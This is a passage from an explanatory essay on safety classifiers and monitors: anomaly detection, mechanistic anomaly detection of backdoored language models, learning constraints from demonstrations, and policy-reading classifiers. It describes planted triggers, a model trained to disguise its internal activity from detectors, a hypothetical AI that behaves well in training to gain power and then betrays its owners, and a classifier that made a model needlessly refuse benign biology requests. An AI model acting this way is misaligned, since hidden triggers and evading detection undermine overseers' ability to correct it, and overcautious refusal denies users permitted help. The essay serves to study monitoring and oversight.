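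The researchers trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that had seen both familiar and unfamiliar examples, to find out how much of the error came from missing features. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two kinds of example in the harder sets. They call its remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible oracle might have reduced it. Much of the detector's other error came from features that were irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar examples. Using the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A designer would therefore have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

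Larger networks and more data, the usual remedies, did not fix the fault. Larger networks learn more features, but even the largest one tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, had over 5 percent irreducible error on a hard test, and the best detection method remained well short of the oracle. More data can worsen detection by methods that measure a network's uncertainty about its own parameters, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar examples accumulate, even though unfamiliar objects can still appear.

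Researchers can also train a network to make uncertain predictions on sample outliers. This improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled. Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters, which are more like porcupines.

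Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings with text, documents and images. A simple classifier with access to labels could usually tell new material from old almost perfectly, while detectors without labels did worse. The gap was extreme for online posts about Mac hardware, where the labeled classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. It was much smaller in the corrected memo test, where the scores were 0.985 with labels and 0.911 without.

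The criticism applies most directly to detectors built on narrow classifiers. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps. Ganguly and colleagues' detector uses general-purpose text models, which presumably retain many more distinctions, but its designers still had to choose a measure of distance without knowing which distinctions would matter.

### Improbable inputs

A detector could instead estimate directly how probable an input is under normal conditions, with no classifier involved. Li and colleagues object that this is still the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x comes from elsewhere are

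$$\frac{P(\text{elsewhere} \mid x)}{P(\text{normal} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{elsewhere})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})} \times \frac{P(\text{elsewhere})}{P(\text{normal})}$$

and the detector estimates only p(x | normal). In one of their examples, normal readings follow a bell curve centered on 0 and readings from elsewhere follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally improbable under normal conditions, so a perfect model of normal readings gives them the same score. Yet a reading of 2 is about 7 times as probable under the other curve as under the normal one, and a reading of −2 is about 400 times *less* probable.

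In this example, a badly wrong model of normal readings makes a better detector. If its center lies far to the left, it scores readings as stranger the further right they are, which is the correct order here. Li and colleagues found something similar with real image features, where detection steadily improved as they deliberately made their model of the familiar images worse.

The score also depends on how the input is expressed. Suppose everything that passes the gate is between 1 and 10 meters long, and all lengths in that range are equally common. A detector that uses length assigns the same density to a 2-meter object and an 8-meter one. If it uses the logarithm of length, the density at 8 meters is four times as high, so a threshold between the two densities would flag the shorter object and pass the longer one. The ratio in Bayes' rule is the same for length and its logarithm, but computing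 it requires some idea of what comes from elsewhere.

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation with low probability. By that definition, these detectors are correct, because they find improbable inputs. But it is a mistake to treat those inputs as intruders, let alone dangerous ones.

### Ten thousand alarms

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

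$$0.9 \times 100 = 90 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999$$

That makes 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, or about one in 112. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one safe input in 11,000.

Classifiers have the same problem with rare dangers, as the nuclear-weapons example showed, but it is likely to be worse for an anomaly detector. A busy service regularly receives harmless but unusual inputs, and new kinds appear whenever its users change their habits. A second check could remove most false alarms. If it kept 90 percent of the real alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, about 81 real and 100 false alarms would remain. But a second anomaly detector would tend to flag the same harmless inputs, so the second check probably needs some standard of danger.

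### Unusual reasons

In 2022, Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip paper, proposed looking for unusual reasons behind a model's predictions instead of unusual inputs. He developed the idea with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, which described it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) For example, a model might predict what cameras guarding a diamond in a vault will show. In the training cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, they might show it because a thief has tampered with them. The picture looks the same, but the model arrives at its prediction differently. A detector that compared the reasons behind predictions could catch the thief without a list of possible tricks.

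ARC's proposed test flags a new case if some set of reasons accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases but not for the new one. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 97 percent of the training cases, guards stopped a thief in 2.9 percent, and tampering slipped into the remaining 0.1 percent. The designers choose an ε larger than the share that tampering could explain, say 1 percent. A set of reasons can then leave out tampering and still account for 99 percent of the cases, but it can't leave out the guards, so the test flags only tampering. If guards had stopped a thief in just 0.5 percent of the cases, a set could leave out both, and the test would also flag a successful defense.

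If the training cases include no robberies, a clever new defense looks as suspicious as tampering, which Christiano describes as a serious problem. In a comment on Christiano's Alignment Forum post (2022), a reader called Vaniver said that the typical important case is one where we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. ARC sketched a possible solution with a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its safety explains both sensors' readings, whereas a thief has to fake each of them. But ARC had mostly put this idea on hold and didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

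Someone would also have to decide how finely to divide reasons. Imagine an AI that behaves well in training because this helps it gain power, and later betrays its owners because that helps it gain power. Under a coarse description, it acted for the same reason both times. A finer description would separate the two cases, but it might also separate a guard stopping a thief who carries a drill from a guard stopping a thief who carries a saw.

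Experiments use simpler substitutes for reasons, such as patterns of internal activity. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports on the language models described earlier, which use a faulty shortcut when the prompt contains certain names. The original experiments used only two names, and the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95. When the team used many names instead, the best detector that judged each question separately averaged 0.87, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognizing a name. A detector that could also examine the whole batch of unlabeled test questions averaged 0.94.

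The final paper by Johnston and colleagues shows how uneven the results were. These are average AUROCs across detectors, for four tasks on which both models had learned the faulty shortcut:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Someone who had tested only arithmetic would have been far too optimistic. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a forum summary of the project, also reports that methods designed to capture a model's mechanisms didn't consistently beat simpler ones that use only its activity.

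More recent results are much better on a narrower problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how well the model still predicts each answer. If two answers rely on the same internal mechanisms, the model's predictions of them should improve and worsen together. An answer is suspicious if its changes don't match those of any trusted example. In one test, a model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance between activity patterns detected this with an AUROC of 0.55, and the new method with 0.98. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model whose trainers had deliberately disguised its internal activity.

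In these language-model tests, the researchers planted the bad behavior themselves. They theorize that a hidden behavior must use parameters that ordinary answers hardly depend on, since otherwise it would damage those answers. This is plausible for a planted trigger, but less so for flattery, which may use the same parameters as ordinary politeness. The method also takes more computing time than comparing activity patterns. Someone still has to set a threshold and supply examples whose answers and mechanisms are both trustworthy.

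### Asking a person

The best reply to these objections is that a detector only has to pick out cases that a person should look at, which is a much weaker demand than drawing the line between safe and dangerous. Christiano similarly says that for AI systems that might turn on their owners, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and then apply oversight to them.

Comparing the burden of reviews with the harm of misses supports this reply. By the same reasoning as for the park camera's threshold, a review by someone who always decides correctly is worthwhile when the probability of danger times the harm of a miss exceeds the burden of the review. In the example with a million inputs, a flagged input has about a 1 in 112 chance of being dangerous, so checking the alarms is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 112 times as bad as a review. Blocking all 10,089 flagged inputs might ruin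 the service, but reviewing them for two minutes each would take about 336 hours, which could be well worth it if the danger is a biological weapon.

This reasoning assumes that the reviewer decides correctly, but an alarm is little help with that decision because it shows only that an input is unusual, not what might be wrong with it. A guard alerted to a man on stilts still needs to know whether the council objects to stilts. If the council never decided, the guard will have to, probably in a hurry and after more than a hundred false alarms.

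Sometimes the person reviewing an alarm can't see the problem. In the vault, the cameras will still show a diamond. Christiano acknowledges that people may be unable to supervise some flagged cases properly, and that in high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what happens during the review, such as whether the gate stays shut in front of an ambulance with unusual paint.

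An explanation of the alarm could help if it were reliable. Angdembay tested explanations that name the internal features most active on days of misuse. Removing those features made the model worse at predicting behavior, but no more so on days of misuse than on ordinary days. The test compares the removal with a similar edit that leaves the features intact, and its result depended heavily on how "similar" was defined. There are two standard definitions. In 33 of 34 runs, a well-chosen change in the definition, no larger than 18 percent of the gap between the two, removed at least 58 percent of the measured effect or reversed it. An analyst who relied on such an explanation might suspect a worker because of a choice the test's designer made.

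Once reviewers have decided enough cases, engineers can add the harmless ones to the reference data, as Feng and colleagues suggest. The man on stilts then becomes normal because a guard let him in, and the guard now does part of the clerk's old job. But reviewers can correct only what the detector flags, and it won't flag the van that comes every morning, even if it is dangerous.

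## Can safety limits be read off from safe behavior?

The town could also study the routes of groundskeepers who know the rules and infer where nobody should drive. Researchers call this inverse constraint learning. Unlike an anomaly detector, it considers what the groundskeepers were trying to do, so it counts a detour around a lawn as evidence that the lawn is off limits only if crossing it would have been quicker.

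### From detours to forbidden places

An early version comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm needs a map of possible moves, a known goal such as keeping trips short, and recorded trips that all respect the rules. It assumes that drivers prefer routes that serve the goal better but don't always pick the best one. If R(ξ) is the score of a route ξ, the probability that a driver takes it is

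$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where Z(C) adds up e^R over all the routes that the forbidden set C still allows. Forbidding a route that nobody took makes Z smaller, so the recorded trips become more probable. The algorithm looks for the set that rules out as much probability as possible without ruling out any recorded trip.

Suppose a driver who was free to go anywhere would cross the lawn on 70 percent of trips. The chance of ten trips in a row avoiding it would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so a rule against crossing the lawn would be a much better explanation for ten such trips. But if the lawn were so far out of the way that a free driver would cross it on only 1 percent of trips, there would be about a 90 percent chance of all ten avoiding it without any rule, so the trips would be almost no evidence of whether the lawn is off limits.

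If nothing stops the search for constraints, it ends by forbidding everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit by less than a threshold. They divided a floor into one-foot squares and tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. It found the obstacle but missed some of its squares, and it also forbade three squares that were free. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but might have added more false constraints. The algorithm also can't learn a constraint that any recorded trip violates. If one recorded trip shows a groundskeeper crossing the lawn to reach an injured child, the algorithm treats the lawn as allowed.

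Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned the search into a game that works with neural networks:

1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible on each task, with nothing forbidden.
2. Compare the agent's behavior with the experts', and choose the constraint that penalizes the agent most relative to the experts.
3. Retrain the agent under that constraint, and repeat.

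One recommendation is to learn safety limits from demonstrations of many tasks, because a single task covers too little ground. In a simulated maze, a network that learned from one task inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. With demonstrations of all ten, it roughly recovered the real walls.

Exact recovery is much harder. Their proof of it requires a different expert for every combination of position and action, or 648 experts for a nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves. They consider this unrealistic, so they prove a weaker result, that with enough tasks, an agent that obeys the learned constraint will be about as safe as the experts, on average, on new tasks of the same kind.

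### Crashed, or about to crash

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that such a method, even when it works perfectly, finds a larger set of states than the *failure set*. For a car in a forest, the failure set consists of the states in which the car is touching a tree. The larger set also includes every state from which the car will hit a tree whatever the driver does. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube.

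A driver told "don't hit a tree" and one told "never get into a position where you can't avoid a tree" have the same best routes. A driver who enters such a position will hit a tree later, so a driver who never hits a tree never enters one. Avoiding these positions also rules out hitting a tree, since they include all collisions. No number of safe demonstrations can therefore show which instruction a driver was following.

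The learning method settles this ambiguity in favor of the larger set. It compares how often an unconstrained agent visits a state s with how often the expert does, and the best possible classifier gives the state the score

$$\hat{c}(s) = \ln\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is the frequency of visits. If both visit a state equally often, it scores 0. If the agent sometimes visits it and the expert never does, the score is infinite and the state counts as forbidden. That applies to the tree, but also to every hopeless approach to it.

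The proof assumes a perfect solver and an expert who visits every safe state at least some of the time. If the expert never visited some safe states, the method would also forbid those. Demonstrations of many tasks make it more plausible that the expert visits every safe state.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle. They used about 200 tasks, each with its own start and goal, and two versions of the car, one with about twice as much control over its speed and turning as the other. They calculated the true unavoidable set for each version. Both the true set and the learned set were larger for the less agile car. The learned sets resembled the true ones but contained errors, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the demonstrations.

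For the agile car, the unavoidable set was hardly larger than the obstacle. According to Qadri and colleagues, earlier studies often used agile machines, which made it seem that the method simply finds the obstacles. Their own car is very simple, described only by its position and heading, so the experiment is better evidence for the theorem than for how well the method would work on a real robot.

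### Ten meters or twenty-five

The learned limit therefore depends on the machine that gave the demonstrations. A car moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 meters, and one that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 meters. If both cars demonstrate safe driving toward a wall, each car's forbidden set at that speed begins at its stopping distance from the wall.

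A limit learned from the car with weak brakes is too strict for the car with strong brakes. Ten meters from the wall, the car with strong brakes could safely be going 10 m/s, but the limit allows only 6.3 m/s. In a tight space, the limit might rule out every route.

A limit learned from the car with strong brakes can be dangerous for the one with weak brakes if it intervenes only when the car is about to enter the forbidden set. The weak car then starts braking 10 meters from the wall and hits it at √(100 − 2 × 2 × 10), or about 7.7 m/s.

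If the weak car instead plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it will start braking 25 meters from the wall, because it can stay out of the forbidden set only by braking sooner. Qadri and colleagues find this kind of transfer harmless when the demonstrations came from a machine so agile that its forbidden set contains only actual failures.

They warn that a limit taken from a *moderately* agile machine would make a less agile one overcautious. That doesn't happen in the braking example, and the warning seems too strong whenever the stronger machine can do everything the weaker one can. A car with weak brakes can't escape from any position that would trap a car with strong brakes, so if it plans to miss the wall, it already avoids all of those positions.

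Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used a learned set to veto actions by the same kind of machine that gave the demonstrations, so the set did not have to transfer to a different kind. They labeled simulated trips as safe or unsafe according to the learned set, then trained one safety filter on those labels and, for comparison, another on the true labels.

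| Simulated machine | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot on a flat surface | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Balancing pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The learned labels worked about as well as the true ones on the two simplest machines, but much worse on the drone. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that saved training time. Without it, the drone's collision rate was 9.3 percent, still six times the rate with true labels. The results also depended heavily on the threshold, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 for different machines. They suggest trying different values on validation data. A designer who compares those values by how often the machine crashes must already be able to recognize a crash.

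### Habits that look like rules

Suppose every groundskeeper avoids the café terrace because the owner always wants to chat. An algorithm built on the assumption that they only want short trips will classify the terrace as off limits. Yang and Sibai acknowledge this problem. Their method compares the expert's route with that of a simple controller that heads for the goal without regard to safety. If the expert departs from the controller's route for a reason other than safety, the method can classify the places the expert skipped as forbidden.

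Adding a groundskeeper who doesn't mind the chat would help, since a recorded trip across the terrace is evidence that crossing it is allowed. But a habit shared by the whole crew looks the same as a rule in the records. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, only an assumption about what the groundskeepers want can distinguish the habit from a rule.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) makes the assumption explicit. The method learns only from safe demonstrations, without trying anything dangerous. It first learns how the machine moves, then imagines small changes to the expert's actions and predicts where they would lead. If a change would have earned more reward than the expert's own actions, the method treats the imagined path as unsafe. For example, if the reward favors short trips, an imagined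 shortcut across the café terrace would earn more than the expert's route, so the method would label it unsafe and train on it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that such a path must break a constraint somewhere, provided that the expert's behavior was the best possible within the constraints, the reward is known and the predictions are correct. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice.

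In four simulated mazes, the researchers divided the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area the two covered. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also had data from possibly unsafe behavior. A robot planning its route with the new method's map spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in places that were actually forbidden, compared with 14 to 21 percent with the earlier method's map. Some of these violations came from the planner, which cut corners in three of the four mazes even when it had the correct map. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers also counted the highest-scoring 15 percent of each map as forbidden. A town using the method would have to decide for itself how much of the park to close.

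### Dangers that nobody approached

The groundskeepers never drive across the pond in winter because they need nothing on the other side, so their trips don't show whether the ice is safe. If the council later sends a robot to collect litter on the far bank, the robot will have a reason to cross that the groundskeepers didn't have.

Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on a simulated grid where the goal was to the right of the start and one rule banned moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm missed this rule because an agent heading for the goal would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

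Other methods do the opposite and treat unseen behavior as unsafe. In Yang and Sibai's simplest test, the learned constraint also covered areas far from the obstacle, because the demonstrations stayed close to it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that treats *any* unseen behavior as unsafe and lets the machine only combine what experts have already done. This method works without information about the experts' goal, but the machine may do very badly on a new task.

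Without evidence about whether the ice will hold, a designer has to choose between a robot that might fall through it and one that refuses many harmless errands. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) analyzes which parts of a constraint can be learned from demonstrations. Its method can guarantee that everything it marks as forbidden really is forbidden, at the risk of leaving out some dangers.

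### Several machines

Qadri and colleagues suggest that future work could collect demonstrations from machines with different abilities, learn a limit from each, and forbid only what all the limits forbid. For the two cars at 10 m/s, the region that both limits forbid begins 10 meters from the wall, which is the strong car's limit. Adding more cars with weak brakes would not change this, but adding a machine that could stop almost instantly would shrink the region almost to the wall itself. This method would also drop restrictions that reflect only one driver's habits, but it would allow something dangerous if even one of the learned limits failed to forbid it.

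Research on learning rewards gives some support for using several machines. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that watching an expert under as few as two sufficiently different sets of physical conditions can resolve the ambiguity about what the expert wants. Their algorithm picks the conditions that would make the next demonstration most informative, for example by changing the friction of an object that a robot handles. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward. The guarantees cover rewards, not forbidden sets, and assume that the designers already know which features the reward depends on.

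### Choosing what the limit can depend on

Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how the machine moves. Suppose the learner records only the car's position, not its speed. Even a car with weak brakes can creep up to the wall, so the only positions that never appear in good demonstrations are inside the wall. The learner would then infer the same limit whether the car's brakes were weak or strong. But a learner that ignores speed also can't learn that cars must slow down near the playground.

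*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how much the choice of features matters. In the experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The researchers trained one safety filter on ordinary camera images and another that also received infrared images. Both filters had examples labeled as failures as well as safe demonstrations. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the camera-only filter failed in 85 percent of trials.

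A simple classifier using the camera model's internal features identified overheating correctly in 87 percent of cases. That score partly hid the problem, since accuracy was only 63 percent when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, and guessing would get 50. Training with infrared images made a robot safer even when it later had only a camera, but also more cautious.

Missing information can also force a filter to refuse safe moves. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sorts a robot's recorded moves into cells of moves that look alike to the filter. If the robot has made 1,000 safe moves and 200 of them share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 20 percent of the safe moves to catch all the unsafe ones. Real filters can make finer distinctions, so the paper uses this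 percentage mainly to compare designs. It compares three filters in a simulated navigation task, with their thresholds set to give the same level of protection. The filter with a separate network trained only to tell safe from unsafe had the least overlap between safe and unsafe moves, refused the fewest safe moves and let the robot reach the most goals.

Another design, *AnySafe* (2025), keeps Qadri and colleagues' two sets separate from the start. It uses one component to recognize failure and another to estimate how close the robot is to a failure it can't avoid. While the robot is in use, a user can supply an image to specify what counts as failure. In principle, the same definition of failure could then apply to a car with strong brakes and one with weak brakes, with the distance to unavoidable failure calculated separately for each. But that calculation relies on a learned model of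 how the machine behaves, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in that model can carry over into the safety limit.

### Learning from accidents

Airports have a more direct source of evidence than the places that careful drivers avoid, because investigators write reports when something goes wrong. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, combined 300 reports of aviation accidents and incidents with records of normal airport traffic to learn readable rules about collisions on runways. (The next section covers readable rules for software agents.)

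A language model turned each report into simple facts, such as which aircraft was landing and on which runway, and a second model did the same for pictures of normal traffic. A logic program then searched for rules that covered the incidents without covering any normal scene. It first tested pairs of one report and one normal scene, and discarded those for which no consistent rule existed. It then added the remaining pairs one by one, keeping each only if some set of rules still fitted all the pairs kept so far. Finally, it dropped rules that covered few incidents.

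The method produced 15 rules, including one that flags a collision risk if an aircraft is landing on a runway that another is crossing. On 38 test scenarios with 44 dangerous and 44 harmless examples, the rules caught 39 of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. With only 44 harmless examples, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6 percent. The rules' F1 score was 94.0, compared with 70.4 for rules that a language model wrote directly from the reports. When the method had only 10 reports to learn from, it caught 16 of the 44 dangerous examples.

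The researchers also wrote a set of rules by hand to check that their vocabulary could express all the scenarios, and these rules classified every test example correctly. They weren't meant to compete with the learned rules, and the researchers may have written them with those scenarios in mind. Still, the result shows that people could write adequate rules for these cases once they had the right terms.

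Experts chose those terms, a fixed list of 13, before the learning began. None of them describes speed, distance or visibility, and the rules don't account for how a situation develops over time. The rule about crossing is therefore the same for an aircraft about to touch down as for one that could still easily abort its landing. A controller who reads the rule can see that it doesn't mention distance and ask the experts to add it.

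## Does giving the classifier a written policy solve the problem?

Nobody can read the boundary of a trained camera the way a controller can read a learned rule about runways, because the camera's boundary exists only as a very large set of numbers. The town could therefore go back to text and leave only the reading to software. The council would write a page that deals with scooters, toy cars and horses in ordinary sentences, and a language model would apply it to each picture. Developers already combine written rules with learning in three main ways:

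| Approach | What people write | What a model learns | How to change the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy read at the time of use | The policy | How to apply whatever policy it receives | Edit the text |
| Policy turned into training data | The policy | How to recognize the content the policy describes | Edit the text, generate new examples and retrain |
| Readable rules revised from cases | The first rules and a vocabulary | Which conditions and exceptions to add | Edit a rule or label more cases |

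### A policy read at the time of use

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. The model classifies text according to a policy supplied with it, reasoning through the policy in writing before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews, without first collecting thousands of examples. OpenAI recommends it when a danger is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when a developer has too few examples to train one, or when a well-explained label matters more than speed.

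OpenAI uses an internal tool of the same kind, called Safety Reasoner. Its staff can change the tool's policies faster than they could retrain a classifier. When the company launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks. The main drawback is the computing power required, since safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of the total in some recent launches. To limit this in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to select which messages Safety Reasoner checks against the policy, so any message they miss is never checked.

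Many businesses need rules that standard lists of harms don't include. For example, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly offered a refund, an offer that an ordinary safety classifier would not have flagged. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained small models to enforce such rules, including "Do not give discounts". They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies.

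They then tested the models on 543 conversations with rules that weren't in the training data. The largest DynaGuard model had an F1 of 73.1 out of 100, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 70.1. Llama Guard 3 scored only 13.1, even though the researchers had given it the rules as a custom category of harm. It had evidently learned to recognize the harms on its own list but not to apply a list written by someone else. DynaGuard's flexibility did little to reduce its performance on ordinary safety tests, where it averaged 81.1, compared with 72.1 for Llama Guard 3.

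Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from their data, and when several people labeled 25 of the test conversations, they agreed on every one. The test therefore measures how well a model applies clear rules. Even clear rules are hard to apply when a policy has dozens of them, or when a rule requires counting how often a customer has said something. Real policies also contain unclear rules, which this test doesn't cover.

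### A policy turned into training data

A large model that reads a long policy for every message may be too slow for a busy service. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in 2025, instead use the policy to create training data. Staff write a "constitution" that lists kinds of allowed and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and mustard gas (forbidden). A language model then writes many requests and answers of each kind, and software varies their language and style. The team trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second updates its score as each piece of an answer appears, so it can stop the answer partway through.

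A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in context. A classifier that uses little compute first checks all traffic, and one that uses more examines only the exchanges the first flags. The system also uses small classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity, much like the ones Google built for Gemini.

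In both designs, the finished classifier runs without referring to the constitution. A language model turns the text into examples, and the classifier is trained on them, so the boundary can depart from the text at either step. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 4 Opus needlessly refused many biology requests, which they attribute mainly to its constitutional classifier. In one case, the user had asked only for a synthetic biology study plan. An outsider can't tell whether the constitution was too broad, the generated examples were misleading, or the classifier extended good examples too far. Anthropic can at least check the first two, and it can start a correction by rewriting sentences in the constitution, as it did for Claude Fable 5.

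### Rules revised from labeled cases

The third approach keeps the finished boundary readable. In Ma, Zhou and colleagues' *AutoSpec* (2026), experts supply the initial safety rules for an AI agent, people label records of the agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and software edits the rules to fit the labels.

Suppose the first rule flags every program that makes a network call. Nine harmless programs that fetch software packages set it off. The software searches for the shortest combination of conditions that separates the mistakes from the correct verdicts, a technique called inductive logic programming, and adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a program that steals passwords through an unusual kind of connection. The software therefore adds a second branch, and the rule becomes

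$$\text{flag} = (\text{network call} \land \neg\,\text{package manager}) \lor (\text{reads credentials} \land \text{external host})$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". An engineer who reads this can see a risk that none of the labels revealed, which is that a malicious program might arrive through a package manager. If a neural network had learned the same exception, the engineer might have found out only after an attack.

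The researchers tested the method on 191 records of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. The software learned from 70 percent of the records, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The experts' original rules had scored 0.698 and 0.493, though on a different selection of records. The code score may be too high because the team had a language model write the harmless programs, with instructions to avoid triggering the conditions from which the rules are built. The robot test used only about 30 records.

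Ten practitioners compared the learned rules with the explanations of a language model that had seen ten labeled examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the rules 4.97 and the language model 3.45 for ease of understanding, and 4.83 and 2.73 for ease of modification. The second gap is larger, perhaps because someone can understand an explanation without knowing which change to the prompt would keep the model from repeating a mistake.

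As with the runway rules, the software can combine only the conditions that experts have given it, between 16 and 24 in each domain. Someone wrote each condition as a small program, so a condition such as "near a danger zone" contains a decision about what counts as dangerous and how close counts as near. But if no combination of conditions fits a labeled case, the engineers learn that their set of conditions is incomplete. A neural network would probably fit the case anyway, without showing them how it did so.

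### Judgments that are only in the labels

Even OpenAI, which promotes classifiers that read a written policy, acknowledges their limits. In *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, the company writes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform the model when it reasons directly from the policy. OpenAI suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks.

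One explanation is that the labels contain judgments that the text leaves out. Suppose the park policy bans motor vehicles, but the clerks have always let children's electric toy cars through without anyone adding an exception. A camera trained on their labels would learn to ignore toy cars. A model given only the written policy would have to guess whether the council meant to ban them, and might well stop them. A set of tens of thousands of labels may contain hundreds of such unwritten exceptions.

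A dedicated classifier may also score higher because it is better at recognizing its subject, for instance at decoding slang. It tends to learn the labelers' habits too, including their mistakes, and if the same people labeled the test, repeating those mistakes raises its score. OpenAI doesn't say how much each of these contributes. To check whether the policy was incomplete, a developer could look for patterns in the cases where the trained classifier does better, add the missing exceptions to the policy, and rerun the test to see whether the gap closes.

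Models also learn from labels how to read a policy. OpenAI gave several models multiple policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b did this for 32.5 percent of the texts, compared with 46.3 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same model with extra training in applying policies, and 52.2 percent for Safety Reasoner. The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. For example, a model that was right about each of five policies 86 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. But every model received the same written policies, so the 14-point gap between the first two came from the extra training.

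OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. The experts' way of reading policies became part of the model, where nobody can look it up. The model writes out its reasoning, which can help a developer find a badly worded sentence in the policy. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy.

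### One image, two policies

A model can appear to follow a written policy while mostly ignoring it. Most policies forbid much the same things, so a model that flags whatever it learned to flag in training will usually be right. To find out whether the text affects what the model flags, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same.

PolicyShiftBench, a test published in July 2026 and used in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), pairs each image with seven or eight different sets of policies on average, making 2,000 cases from 265 images. All but three of the images are allowed in some cases and blocked in others. For instance, a picture of a poster with a web address on it is allowed under a policy against hate speech but blocked under one against spam.

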